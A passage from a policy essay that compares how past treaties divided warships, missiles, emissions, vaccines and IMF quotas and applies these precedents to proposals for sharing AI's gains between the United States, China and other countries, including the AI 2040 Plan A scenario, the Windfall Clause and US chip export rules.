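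The main objection to the plan as a bargain between rivals is that China might stay out, and that racing or conflict could follow. Forethought lists this among the drawbacks of an international project. The proposal invites China to join and buy equity, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Intelsat does not show that this would be enough. It began as an American-led group without the Soviet Union, and it could succeed without Soviet consent because a small rival telephone network did little harm, whereas a Chinese AI project outside the agreement would keep the race going.

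Secrecy is another difficulty. An online forum commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project involving many governments could stop the technology from spreading. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has more important military uses than communications satellites did, and suggests limiting full access to a few founders. That would protect the technology better but make membership worth less to the other members.

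The plan also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate. Its members would make permanent arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. In 1964 the allies could trust such a promise because they expected to be stronger by the time they renegotiated. Forethought notes that American dominance in AI might grow instead, which would make Washington less willing to trade later influence for early control. Its partners would then have less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first.

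## Which ratios have states accepted for warships, missiles, emissions and vaccines?

Intelsat based its members' first shares on telephone traffic. Forty years earlier, the main naval powers had similarly divided battleships starting from the fleets they already had.

### Five, five and three

On November 12, 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by calling on the naval powers to stop building battleships, scrap specified ships and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States and Britain would each cut their fleets to about 500,000 tons and Japan to 300,000. The reference publisher EBSCO says this 5:5:3 ratio roughly matched existing naval strength. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

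The United States and Japan disagreed about how to measure "existing strength" in warships. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to how complete each one was. Japanese experts wanted to count only finished ships, which made Japan's fleet look larger relative to the American one. Japan's planners demanded at least 70 percent of American strength, and the Americans would concede no more than 60 percent, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

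Those ten points mattered because naval officers of the time assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean had to be about one and a half times as large as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's if Japan had 70 percent, and 1.67 times as large if Japan had 60 percent. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that Japan's navy thought it needed 70 percent to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy basically agreed, so it insisted on 60 percent for Japan.

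Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60 percent over the protests of his own officers. He wanted good relations with the United States, and Japan could not afford a building race. In return he obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Without stronger bases there, the American fleet would have found it harder to fight near Japan, which partly made up for the security Japan lost by accepting less tonnage. The simplicity of 5:5:3 may have helped the Americans, but they did not have to rely on it, because their codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Kato had permission to settle for 60.

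The limits were low enough that most signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to the U.S. Navy. But many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a national humiliation, and they gradually took control of Japan's navy. At a second conference, in London in 1930, Japan won 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Later that year, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had accepted those terms.

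In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then demanded a "common upper limit", the same for every navy, and walked out of further talks in January 1936 when the others refused. The treaty lapsed at the end of that year. Resentment of the ratio was only one cause of Japan's withdrawal. Japan had already seized Manchuria and quit the League of Nations, and a government planning further expansion might have rejected any limit that left it unable to win a war.

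### Equal ceilings for missiles

SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, was also unequal. In 1972 it froze each side's missile launchers at roughly the number it had or was building.

| Agreement | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Up to 1,710 missile launchers | Up to about 2,350 |
| Vladivostok accord, 1974 | 2,400 launchers and bombers | 2,400 |
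| INF Treaty, 1987 | No intermediate-range missiles on land | None |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads | 6,000 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | 1,550 |

The American negotiators could accept the smaller number because SALT I did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and the United States led in both. But the unequal totals looked bad. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union, and every later treaty on long-range weapons set equal limits.

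Equal ceilings also simplified the bargaining. Once both sides accept parity, they negotiate one number instead of two, and changing it gives neither an advantage over the other. In July 2009 the American and Russian presidents announced that the next warhead limit would be between 1,500 and 1,675. Nine months later they signed New START, which set the limit at 1,550.

The hard part was deciding what to count. Soviet negotiators wanted to include British and French missiles, and American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. The Americans worried more about the Soviet Union's very large missiles, which could each carry many warheads. At Vladivostok, Leonid Brezhnev dropped the demand about aircraft, and the Americans let him keep the large missiles. New START counted each bomber as one warhead toward its limit, although an American B-52 could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise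 missiles.

Equal limits can also require very unequal cuts. Under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the imbalance partly because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet cities within minutes, while the missiles he gave up could not reach the United States.

### New START ends, and China does not fit

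New START expired on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that the United States and Russia were holding no talks and that Moscow saw no point in making new offers.

Russia had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides negotiated. President Trump rejected the offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but have not begun negotiating limits.

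China has resisted a three-way treaty, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) points to China's smaller arsenal as a reason. At the start of 2025 China had about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000. A freeze at those levels would have fixed a ratio of about 5:5:0.6, much worse for China than 5:5:3 was for Japan. An equal ceiling near the American and Russian level would let China build thousands more warheads, while one near the Chinese level would require the other two to destroy almost nine tenths of theirs.

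The Arms Control Association proposes a freeze by these three countries plus Britain and France to improve the conditions for talks on cuts. A temporary freeze is a smaller concession for China than a permanent ratio would be, but China would have to trust that the freeze was temporary.

Equal ceilings would be difficult to agree on for AI too. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted them only after their arsenals had become roughly comparable, and the American lead in compute is now about seven to one.

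### Emissions and the choice of a starting point

Climate negotiators have three well-known principles for dividing the work of cutting emissions. The first is an equal right for everyone to use the atmosphere, so countries should get emission allowances in proportion to population. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, argued for this in 1991. The second is historical responsibility, under which the countries that have emitted most should do most of the cutting. The third is ability to pay, under which richer countries should pay more of the cost.

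The table shows what each principle would mean, using the population and market-rate GDP shares given earlier and approximate figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. It also includes grandfathering, a rule that bases future allowances on current emissions.

| Principle | What countries divide | US | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | Allowances | 4% | 18% | 18% |
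| Grandfathering | Allowances | 13% | 32% | 8% |
| Historical responsibility | Costs | 24% | 15% | 3% |
| Ability to pay | Costs | 26% | 17% | 3% |

Under equal allowances per person, the United States would have to cut its emissions by about two thirds or buy permits from countries such as India. If world emissions stayed at around 38 billion tons a year and permits cost $50 a ton, buying them would cost the United States more than $160 billion a year. China would also have to buy permits, although its negotiators have often stressed emissions per person. Equal allowances would have left China with permits to sell when its emissions per person were well below the world average.

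Shares based on historical responsibility depend on the start date chosen, much as the seabed formulas depend on the choice of η. The American total is much larger than China's if the count starts with the Industrial Revolution, but China's is larger if it starts in 1990, when the first report of the UN's climate panel made ignorance a weak excuse. Ability to pay needs no start date and produces a similar division between the two countries, but it ignores who caused the problem. Negotiators tend to cite the principle that costs their own country least.

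The 1992 climate convention mentions both responsibility and capability but gives no numbers for either. Governments first set numbers in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which gave industrial countries emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, relative to 1990 levels, and gave developing countries none. The European Union had proposed a 15 percent cut for all industrial countries. The final targets were cuts of 8 percent for the EU, 7 percent for the United States and 6 percent for Japan, while Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990 and Australia could emit 8 percent more.

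Percentage cuts largely preserve existing differences. In 1990 the average American emitted about 20 tons of carbon dioxide and the average Indian less than one. A 7 percent cut lowers the American figure only to 18.6 tons. The choice of base year also favored some countries. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third after the Soviet collapse, so a target at the 1990 level gave it a large surplus of allowances to sell.

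The US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty limiting emissions that did not also bind developing countries. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew from it. EU members, however, divided their joint target partly by wealth and need. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 21 percent, while Portugal could increase its by 27 percent.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments stopped trying to divide the effort of cutting emissions. Each country chooses its own target and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. Nearly every government joined, including China's and India's, because nobody had to accept another country's idea of a fair share. But the targets need not be enough, taken together, to meet the agreed temperature goal, and so far they have not been. Even so, the United States left for the second time in January 2026.

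Governments agreed on totals for climate aid, but without a formula for how much each donor should pay. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020, and in 2024 governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. These are the sort of round numbers that Schelling expected bargainers to settle on.

### A fifth of the vaccines

Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after a pandemic in which rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Under a bargain called pathogen access and benefit sharing, countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous new pathogens, and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Developing countries feared giving up their data and then going without the products, which made this one of the hardest parts to negotiate, according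 to The Peninsula.

Under Article 12 of the agreement, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer is to give the WHO rapid access during a pandemic to a target of 20 percent of its production as it comes off the line. It must donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would therefore donate at least 10 million, offer up to another 10 million at affordable prices, and sell the other 80 million to any buyer.

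Developing countries had a fixed percentage as one of their main requests, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). The precedent was the WHO's 2011 framework for pandemic influenza, under which vaccine makers had committed roughly 10 percent of future production.

The agreement has one rule for how many doses companies hand over to the WHO and another for who receives them, which is based on health risk and need. This is still far from equal shares per person. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have roughly half the world's people, so even if they received the entire 20 percent, they would get about two fifths of an equal share and would have to buy the rest.

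The percentages have no effect yet because the agreement cannot enter into force without an annex that explains how the exchange works (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). African countries want countries or regions to keep control of the pathogen data and release it only to manufacturers that have signed contracts to share the benefits. The EU opposes standard contracts, which its chief negotiator criticizes as a "transactional approach" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Speaking for a group of developing countries, Indonesia replied that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has committed to.

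The disagreement is partly about bargaining power. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged a view that manufacturers could get genetic sequences anyway. If so, countries that supply pathogens have little to withhold, which makes binding contracts more necessary because these countries cannot enforce the exchange themselves.

Negotiators have held nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without agreeing on the annex. In November, Brazil's co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). More rounds will follow in January, February and March. The deadline is now the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in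 January 2026.

### A formula that starts from the answer

Negotiators have adjusted the formula for IMF quotas to get results they could accept, although the quotas look more like the product of a formula than any of these numbers do. The 2008 version combines GDP with measures of trade, economic volatility and reserves, then raises each country's result to the power of 0.95, which shrinks large shares relative to small ones. This step reduces a 1,000-fold gap between two countries to about 700-fold.

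Without that step, the formula would have cut the combined share of 71 of the poorest members by 2.16 percentage points, according to a critique posted by Brookings (2016). The negotiators had said they wanted to protect those members. Another paper from the same negotiations, also posted by Brookings (2016), calls such additions "gimmicks" that hide a bad formula. The IMF is fairly open about the aim. In principles published in April, the IMF (2026) repeated that the formula should give results "broadly acceptable to the membership" and warned against large changes in any country's share in a single review.

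When IMF members could not agree on new quota shares in 2023, they raised every quota by 50 percent, which left the shares unchanged. Countries with nearly 93 percent of the votes approved the plan, as Shalal reported for Reuters, although it delayed gains for China, India and Brazil. China has about 6 percent of the quotas but produces 17 percent of world output at market rates. The United States has enough votes to block major changes by itself. Even this simple increase has been slow to take effect. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, reports that the deadline for members' consent had moved to November 15, 2026.

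### Do the cases share a pattern?

| Agreement | Equal limits for the main rivals | Simple number | Based on existing shares | Equal per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | US and Britain only | 5:5:3 | Yes | No |
| SALT I | No | No | Yes | No |
| Later US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties | Yes | Mostly | Loosely | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | No | Whole percentages | Yes | No |
| Paris Agreement | No | Only for aid | Each country decides | No |
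| Pandemic Agreement | No | 10 and 20 percent | No | No, but need counts |
| IMF increase of 2023 | No | 50 percent | Yes | No |

None of these agreements gave countries equal amounts per person. Existing shares were the most common starting point, and parity appeared only in arms control, between states that were already close in the relevant kind of strength. Nearly all the agreements used simple numbers, but often only after bargaining had decided most of the outcome. For example, nobody could have predicted Kyoto's emissions cuts of 8, 7 and 6 percent from a principle.

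New START is the best evidence that states are drawn to parity itself, but it is ambiguous. The United States and Russia accepted the same limits in 2010, even though Russia's economy was about a tenth the size of the American one. But Russia had a comparable arsenal and could have destroyed the United States, so power could also explain the equal limits. The naval parity of 1922 is just as ambiguous, because Britain gave up its traditional supremacy and accepted equality with the United States, which could afford to outbuild it.

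Some agreements outside the table take account of population or income. UN members pay regular dues according to national income, with a discount for countries where the average income is low. No member pays more than 22 percent of the total, which is the United States' share, and China pays about 20 percent. Most decisions in the EU's Council require the support of governments that represent 65 percent of the EU's population. So states can accept such rules, at least for modest sums or among close partners.

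More importantly, a table of signed agreements leaves out every rule that a powerful country refused. Equal emissions per person would be missing even if most governments considered it the obvious rule, because the countries that stood to lose could refuse to sign. The seven rows are also a small, non-random sample, and the later nuclear treaties copied one another.

Even the favored kinds of rule, such as equal percentage cuts and parity, have sometimes failed. Negotiators left the EU's proposed flat 15 percent emissions cut out of the Kyoto Protocol, and Japan's demand for naval equality ended the talks in 1936. In 1927 the United States and Britain met in Geneva to extend their battleship parity to cruisers. Both accepted equality in principle, but the British wanted many small cruisers to guard their trade routes and the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones. After six weeks they left without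 a treaty because they could not agree on what counted as equal cruiser fleets.

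## What has been proposed for sharing AI itself?

The most detailed proposal for AI would set equal limits, like those the United States and the Soviet Union accepted for missiles. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out Plan A, in which American and Chinese AI systems stay under the same limit until 2040. Nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, before then. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast, and the project gives it or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

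### One ceiling for two powers

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China first locate nearly all of the world's AI chips and move them into data centers that both can inspect. They then agree on a limit to how capable AI systems may become. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries raise this limit together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, they stop raising it for several years. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell the models, and people everywhere can use them. The companies must also publish their training methods so that those behind can catch up.

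Alexander thinks China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would welcome an "enforced tie". The tie would give both countries equally capable models, but they could still run very different numbers of copies. If the United States kept 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China 10 percent, the United States could run about seven copies of a model for every Chinese copy.

Plan A has a different rule for economic growth. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries limit themselves to one doubling a year by capping and trading compute. The reason, according to Alexander, is that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the United States would pull ahead by a factor of nine within a decade. If both economies doubled every year, the American economy would stay about 1.6 times as large as China's at market exchange rates. Plan A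 therefore sets equal limits on the quality of AI but preserves existing shares of wealth, the starting point that states have most often accepted in other agreements.

A cap-and-trade system also needs a rule for dividing the permits. Suppose the cap allows 100 units of new compute, and the United States wants 70 of them and China 30. If each country receives 50 permits, the United States has to buy 20 from China. If permits are divided in proportion to installed compute, the United States receives 88 and China 12, so China has to buy 18 from the United States. Each country builds the same amount under both rules, but the choice of rule determines which one pays the other.

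Other countries join later, with little or no vote. In return for following the rules, they get data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander does not say how large a share. He calls the offer "a nice gesture" and doubts that it is necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Friedman disagrees, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage over the supply of chips. He expects them to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Some of the promised data centers would be placed in countries such as Mongolia and Canada so that a rival could destroy them if the deal collapsed.

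The scenario is vague about shares, which matters less because it projects so much growth. It includes a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 per person in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices. For 350 million Americans, the first payment would cost about $8.8 trillion, more than a quarter of current US output. The 2035 payment would cost $560 trillion, nearly five times current world output. Alexander concludes that the surplus could satisfy everyone. That is plausible for houses and medicine, but growth cannot make each country stronger than the other.

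### Will both sides want the deal at the same time?

Friedman thinks better inspections would not resolve the conflict between what would attract Beijing and what Washington would accept, because inspections can show whether a country is keeping a deal but can't make it want one. Even if Chinese leaders fully understood the dangers of AI, they might still prefer weaker systems of their own to stronger ones under foreign inspection.

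A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would think it needed rescuing. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, as the side falling behind usually does.

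If this reply is right, one of the two governments will probably be interested in a deal at any given time, but a deal needs both. The opportunity therefore seems fairly narrow, limited to times when neither government is confident of winning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, now thinks the United States should instead regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, Washington could gain time without giving China anything in return, and would have less reason to offer the generous terms in Plan A.

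Friedman would start with much smaller trades that either side could reverse, such as relief from some export controls in return for limited inspections. Small trades also avoid the question of who gets how much of the future. They might set a precedent for answering it, but governments that expected this would bargain harder over the first trade.

### Two votes and no tiebreaker

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A has rules for monitoring how each country uses its compute but none for deciding what to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other on the phone until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. More generally, countries in the scenario ban whatever a majority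 considers unsafe, with votes weighted by "bargaining clout".

According to the critique, agreements exist to replace this sort of contest. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is supposed to produce different results than raw power would. A government would also hesitate to make its economy vulnerable to a rival without knowing how the two would settle disputes. Adding a procedure for this would be hard, because Washington and Beijing would each reject one that favored the other. If other countries broke ties, both powers would have to trust them.

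The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He also defended the loose version as better than the present situation, where governments have no deal and no clear view of each other's research.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted each other, and the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project, but their staffs stayed in constant contact and traded supplies for military help. He expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to work together in a similar way, instead of signing a treaty and going home. The wartime alliance shows that rivals can cooperate without a formula, but those allies had a visible common enemy, and their cooperation faded soon after they defeated it.

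One simple rule for the ceiling is that a capability stays forbidden until both countries approve it. If the United States would allow a level of 100 and China a level of 80, the ceiling would be 80. Neither government would have to trust a third party, and mistakes would tend toward caution. But whichever country gained from delay could refuse every increase or demand payment for each one.

### Ten-billionths of the universe

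*AI 2040: Plan A* ends with people dividing the resources of space, each receiving a nearly equal claim. One participant in the online discussion of the scenario puts each claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. By one estimate, spacecraft could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so each of ten billion people would get the equivalent of about two.

People can sell their claims, and the Epilogue accepts that the wealthy may end up with far more than everyone else. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that this gap would matter much more than inequality in mansions. If people can live for as long as they have energy to run on, the owner of 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. The essay compares the plan to Russia's privatization in the 1990s, when citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many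 sold them cheaply, and a few people soon controlled much of the economy.

Whether this would happen again depends mostly on the price. If all the claims together were worth as much as everything people own today, about $500 trillion, each galaxy would cost $25,000. A group with 40 percent of the world's wealth could then buy at most 40 percent of the claims, and only by spending everything it had. At a tenth of that price, the same group could buy every galaxy for a quarter of its wealth. Participants in the *AI 2040: Plan A* discussion doubted that buyers could afford more than a small minority of the claims. But people who urgently need money often sell assets for far less than those assets will later be worth.

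One option considered for the scenario is a waiting period before anyone may sell. The critical essay would ban sales altogether, as many countries do for organs and pension rights. However, a ban would prevent people who would rather have a better life on Earth from trading for one.

Another safeguard is to distribute the resources in stages. The AI Futures Project suggests handing out 10 percent at first, 10 percent after a century, 10 percent after a millennium, and so on. People could then correct a bad first division, and those born later would get something. The essay also proposes staging by distance. People now would divide only what lies within 1,000 light-years of Earth, and each further 1,000-light-year shell would be left to a later process. If stars were evenly spread, the shell between 1,000 and 2,000 light-years would hold seven times as many as the region divided first.

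In later rounds, people could cheat in a new way, by copying themselves or raising many loyal descendants to collect more shares. The essay suggests counting all copies of a person as one claimant. That would work for exact copies, but someone would have to decide how different a copy must become before it counts as a separate person.

Staging also weakens the incentive to grab wealth before the first division. The Epilogue otherwise strengthens that incentive, because if money can buy galaxies, people have a reason to take reckless risks now, including with AI safety, to be rich when the sales start. The Epilogue proposes reserving 10 percent of resources for people who behaved altruistically, but according to the essay, people would probably fake altruism to qualify.

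Giving every person an equal claim would also give countries very unequal claims, since about 18 percent of the world's people live in China and 4 percent in the United States. A government could also take control of its citizens' claims. An autocrat might then permanently rule a fixed part of the universe, with power over more people than have ever lived. The proposed remedy is a short list of universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture, and perhaps a right to leave. Participants in the *AI 2040: Plan A* discussion disagree about whether this is enough. Some compare it to the religious tolerance that ended many wars in Europe, while others fear that AI could keep whole populations loyal to one creed forever.

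Someone would have to enforce those rules across distances that light takes millions of years to cross. The project's Space Governance Supplement suggests sending a guardian AI with every spacecraft to stop settlers from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought develops the idea but would oppose it without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Even if it worked perfectly, such a guardian would not act against a peaceful dictatorship.

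### Is one share per person the natural choice?

Some writers on AI safety consider equality among all living people the most obvious focal point. They are usually addressing the broader question of whose wishes a superintelligence should serve, but their argument also applies to resources.

One argument for giving every living person an equal share is that exceptions multiply. If some people want to count animals, others will ask to count future generations, ancestors or God, and each group may refuse to join unless it gets its way. Counting every living person once gives negotiators a place to stop. A simple rule would also make it easier to check that an AI's instructions matched what the parties had agreed. Supporters of equal shares would rather not argue over improvements, because almost any reasonable division is much better than a fight for control.

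Skeptics reply that nobody can name a bargaining problem that the parties solved by giving everyone in the world equal weight. They expect a handful of powerful people, some of them speaking for nations, to divide the gains to suit themselves. They consider democracy a weak counterexample because governments shared power partly because they needed educated and willing workers, a need that would disappear if AI did the work.

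The skeptics have the stronger historical argument, since the arms, climate and vaccine agreements never gave countries equal amounts per person. Supporters can answer that those agreements covered cuts and contributions, not a vast new resource that nobody owned. But a focal point has to be obvious to the people negotiating. A random group of strangers might well settle on equal shares, while two governments negotiating alone could find splitting the resource in half at least as natural, and the US government would have a strong reason to prefer that.

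### Sharing through companies

Two other proposals would share the gains without asking governments to divide them. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise that AI companies make in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band:

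| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Rate on that part of the profit |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now about $118.2 trillion, so payments would begin at a profit of $118 billion. A company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe 1 percent of the part between $118 billion and $1.18 trillion, plus 20 percent of the rest. The total would be about $374 billion, or an eighth of its profit. Divided equally among everyone in the world, that would be about $46 per person.

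The promise costs a company little when it signs, because profits on this scale are unlikely, and it might earn the company goodwill. Governments have the same advantage when they divide something before knowing who will have it. But once the profits arrive, the company has every reason to avoid paying. It could spend the money on new data centers and report little profit, or move the business to a firm that never signed. OpenAI made a related promise when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. It dropped such limits in its 2025 restructuring, long before any investor had reached them.

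The clause also fixes how much a company gives but not who receives it, so a second rule would have to divide the money. The clause resembles the Pandemic Agreement's 20 percent target for vaccines in this respect.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes relying on ownership instead. One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors all over the world would hold their shares. Governments would reduce the risk of a state seizing the investors' property. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and follow government rules for responsible development, and countries could add any international agreements that proved desirable and feasible.

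The implied rule is that people gain in proportion to what they invest. It needs no new treaty and uses an existing market, but it gives most to those who already have money. Norway's national wealth fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, roughly 20 times Norway's share of the world population. Most poor countries have no comparable savings. The company's home country would also tax its profits first. On a profit of $100 billion, the US federal rate of 21 percent would leave $79 billion, of which foreigners with 40 percent of the shares would own $31.6 billion.

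One commenter on the online version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would accept the plan only if the company put most of the investment into safety research and regulators greatly reduced the stakes of existing owners. The second condition conflicts with Bostrom's aim of protecting investors from expropriation.

Rivals could hold shares in each other's AI companies as insurance against losing the race. If American and Chinese investors each owned half of the other country's AI industry, both would receive half of the combined profits, whoever won. The two governments are moving away from this. The United States restricts its citizens' investments in Chinese AI and can block foreign purchases of sensitive American companies. Shares would also do little to divide power, because a minority owner cannot decide which armies may use a company's models.

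### Washington's tiers and deals

In January 2025, US President Joe Biden's administration tried to divide AI chips by formula, announcing a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Each remaining country could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if its government signed a security agreement. Approved companies could bring in more.

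Every country in the middle group had the same limit on chips, whatever its size. Switzerland, with nine million people, was allowed as many as India, or about 160 times as many per person. This simple limit did not prevent disputes, but most of the complaints were about which countries belonged in which group. Poland, for instance, objected to being ranked below other NATO members.

President Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and turned to separate deals. That month Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The old limit would have allowed 50,000 over three years.

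The administration also began to sell China access to American chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales there. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the decision to resume sales of one of these chips, the H20, angered Washington's national security experts. *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* (Hashim, 2025) calls the agreement a bad deal for American security because the United States was giving up advanced chips for about $2 billion.

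The January 2026 rules for the more powerful H200 raised the government's cut to 25 percent. They also limited Chinese buyers to half as many chips of each type as American customers buy. That limit amounts to a 67:33 split between the two countries, much closer to equal than the 88:12 split of installed compute. But it applies to a chip that was no longer Nvidia's best, and the United States can change it at any time.

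Washington has a program that promotes complete packages of American chips, data centers and models to friendlier countries. *America's AI Exports Program*, a paper by the American think tank Institute for Progress, advises the government to address buyers' concerns about sovereignty by offering data centers inside the buyer's country, along with "confidential computing", which is hardware that protects data even while a chip is processing it.

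These features protect a buyer's data better than its access to AI. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), countries that rely on American or Chinese AI risk restricted service, unfavorable terms and the loss of the most advanced capabilities, while those that avoid it risk becoming weak. A local data center makes a sudden cutoff harder, but the country would still need new chips and models from abroad within a few years.

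### Equal rights and a small fund

China's government has said since 2023 that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

An equal right to develop AI does not guarantee an equal share of it. Like the Outer Space Treaty's promise that all countries may explore space, it forbids exclusion but leaves each country with whatever it can afford. The principle also serves China's interests, because it makes American export controls look illegitimate without committing China to any particular payment. China's most concrete contribution so far comes from its companies, which publish many of their best models for anyone to download. This shares AI without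 a formula for dividing it, although a country still needs chips to run the models.

Developing countries asked for computing capacity, training, technology transfer and money in the UN talks that led to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Their requests don't follow a shared formula. A small island state may mainly want engineers and a subscription to an AI service, while India wants chips for its own industry, so a single rule for all four goods would suit few of these countries.

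UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global AI fund of about $3 billion for such purposes. That is less than half a percent of what the largest American technology companies may spend on compute clusters in 2026. On November 23 he also called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework would include independent oversight, but it does not address how to divide the gains.

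Sharing and safety could still support each other. Forethought suggests that if the United States credibly committed to sharing benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty, those countries would feel less need to race. The fund and the export program fall far short of such a commitment, because the fund is tiny and the US government can cancel a sale.

### Chips, access or money?

Which of these goods could two governments most easily divide by a rule that both can see? The table compares them.

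| Good | What both sides can count | What they would still dispute | Effect on the recipient's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Units delivered | Type, age, power supply and upkeep | Large |
| Access to models | Prices and published limits | Quality, speed and cutoffs | Small while the giver can revoke it |
| Money | Payments received | Which income the share comes from | Depends on how the recipient spends it |

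Chips are physical objects, but they are harder to divide than they look because a fixed number soon becomes a small share of world capacity. If that capacity doubled every nine months, a stock of chips that began as 10 percent of the total would fall to 0.6 percent in three years. An agreement would therefore have to promise a share of each year's production and decide how many old chips equal a new one. Giving chips to a rival also directly strengthens that rival.

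Chips are better suited to being capped than to being given away. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count the output and each country could accept the same cap. But an equal cap does little for countries that only want to benefit from AI if they can't afford enough chips to reach it.

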